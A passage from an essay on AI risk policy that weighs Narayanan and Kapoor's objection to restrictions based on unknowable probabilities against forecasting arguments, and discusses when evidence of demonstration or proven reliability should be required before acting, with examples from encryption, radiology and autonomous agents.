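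Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some restrictions on AI could increase the risks they are meant to reduce. Limiting advanced models to a few companies, for example, could leave fewer outsiders able to study them and build defences. They also think a state needs to justify burdensome restrictions with reasons that people who disagree about the risk can accept, and a guess doesn't meet that standard.

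One reply is that if nobody knows the probability, nobody can be confident that it is too low to matter, so a decision to do nothing also rests on a guess. This is right about what people can confidently believe, but it only partly answers the argument about justification, because a government usually owes people more of an explanation when it forbids something than when it leaves them alone.

Another reply comes from Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, she argues that probabilities let people check who has been right about AI, and that they work best alongside scenarios and other methods. "A serious risk" can mean 1% to one official and 40% to another, so officials who give numbers can at least see that they disagree. But forecasts can be checked mainly on questions that resolve soon and often, such as next year's test scores.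 Forecasters have a mixed record even on those, and that record is little evidence of how well they can predict extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against policies that make sense only if the probability is above some precise figure that nobody can establish. It is weaker against policies that are worthwhile at any plausible probability. They accept this, since they favour policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible, such as fixing software flaws, which human hackers also exploit.

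Quantum computing is a hard case for their view. According to Hickman, they make an exception for forecasts about purely physical systems. Shor's result is mathematics, but when someone will build a machine that can use it depends on money, talent and ideas that nobody has had yet, so the exception doesn't clearly cover forecasts of that date. Governments can still make a reasonable decision because they need only a rough probability over several decades, and the main harm if they are wrong is that they upgraded some computers too early.

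### Matching the evidence to the decision

Some decisions need neither a working instance nor proof of reliability, because they require little compared with the possible loss or take so long to carry out that people must begin before they know. Examples include replacing encryption, testing new models for dangerous abilities, making a vaccine that may never be used, and agreeing in advance what to do if a model passes a certain test. The decision also depends on whether a single success could do the damage, as decrypting a stolen archive of state secrets could.

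Waiting for a demonstration makes sense when acting is expensive and there will still be time to act afterwards. A company considering building a factory for household robots should first see one work in an ordinary home. Lawmakers writing detailed technical rules also need a working example to examine, because the right rules depend on how the technology works.

Proven reliability matters when people are about to give up the alternative. If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice in 2016 and stopped training radiologists, today's shortage would be worse, and training a new radiologist takes about a decade. The same standard applies to taking the driver out of a car or letting an agent send unchecked refunds. It also applies to the new encryption, which is a good reason to keep using the old kind alongside it until cryptographers have spent more years trying to break the new one.
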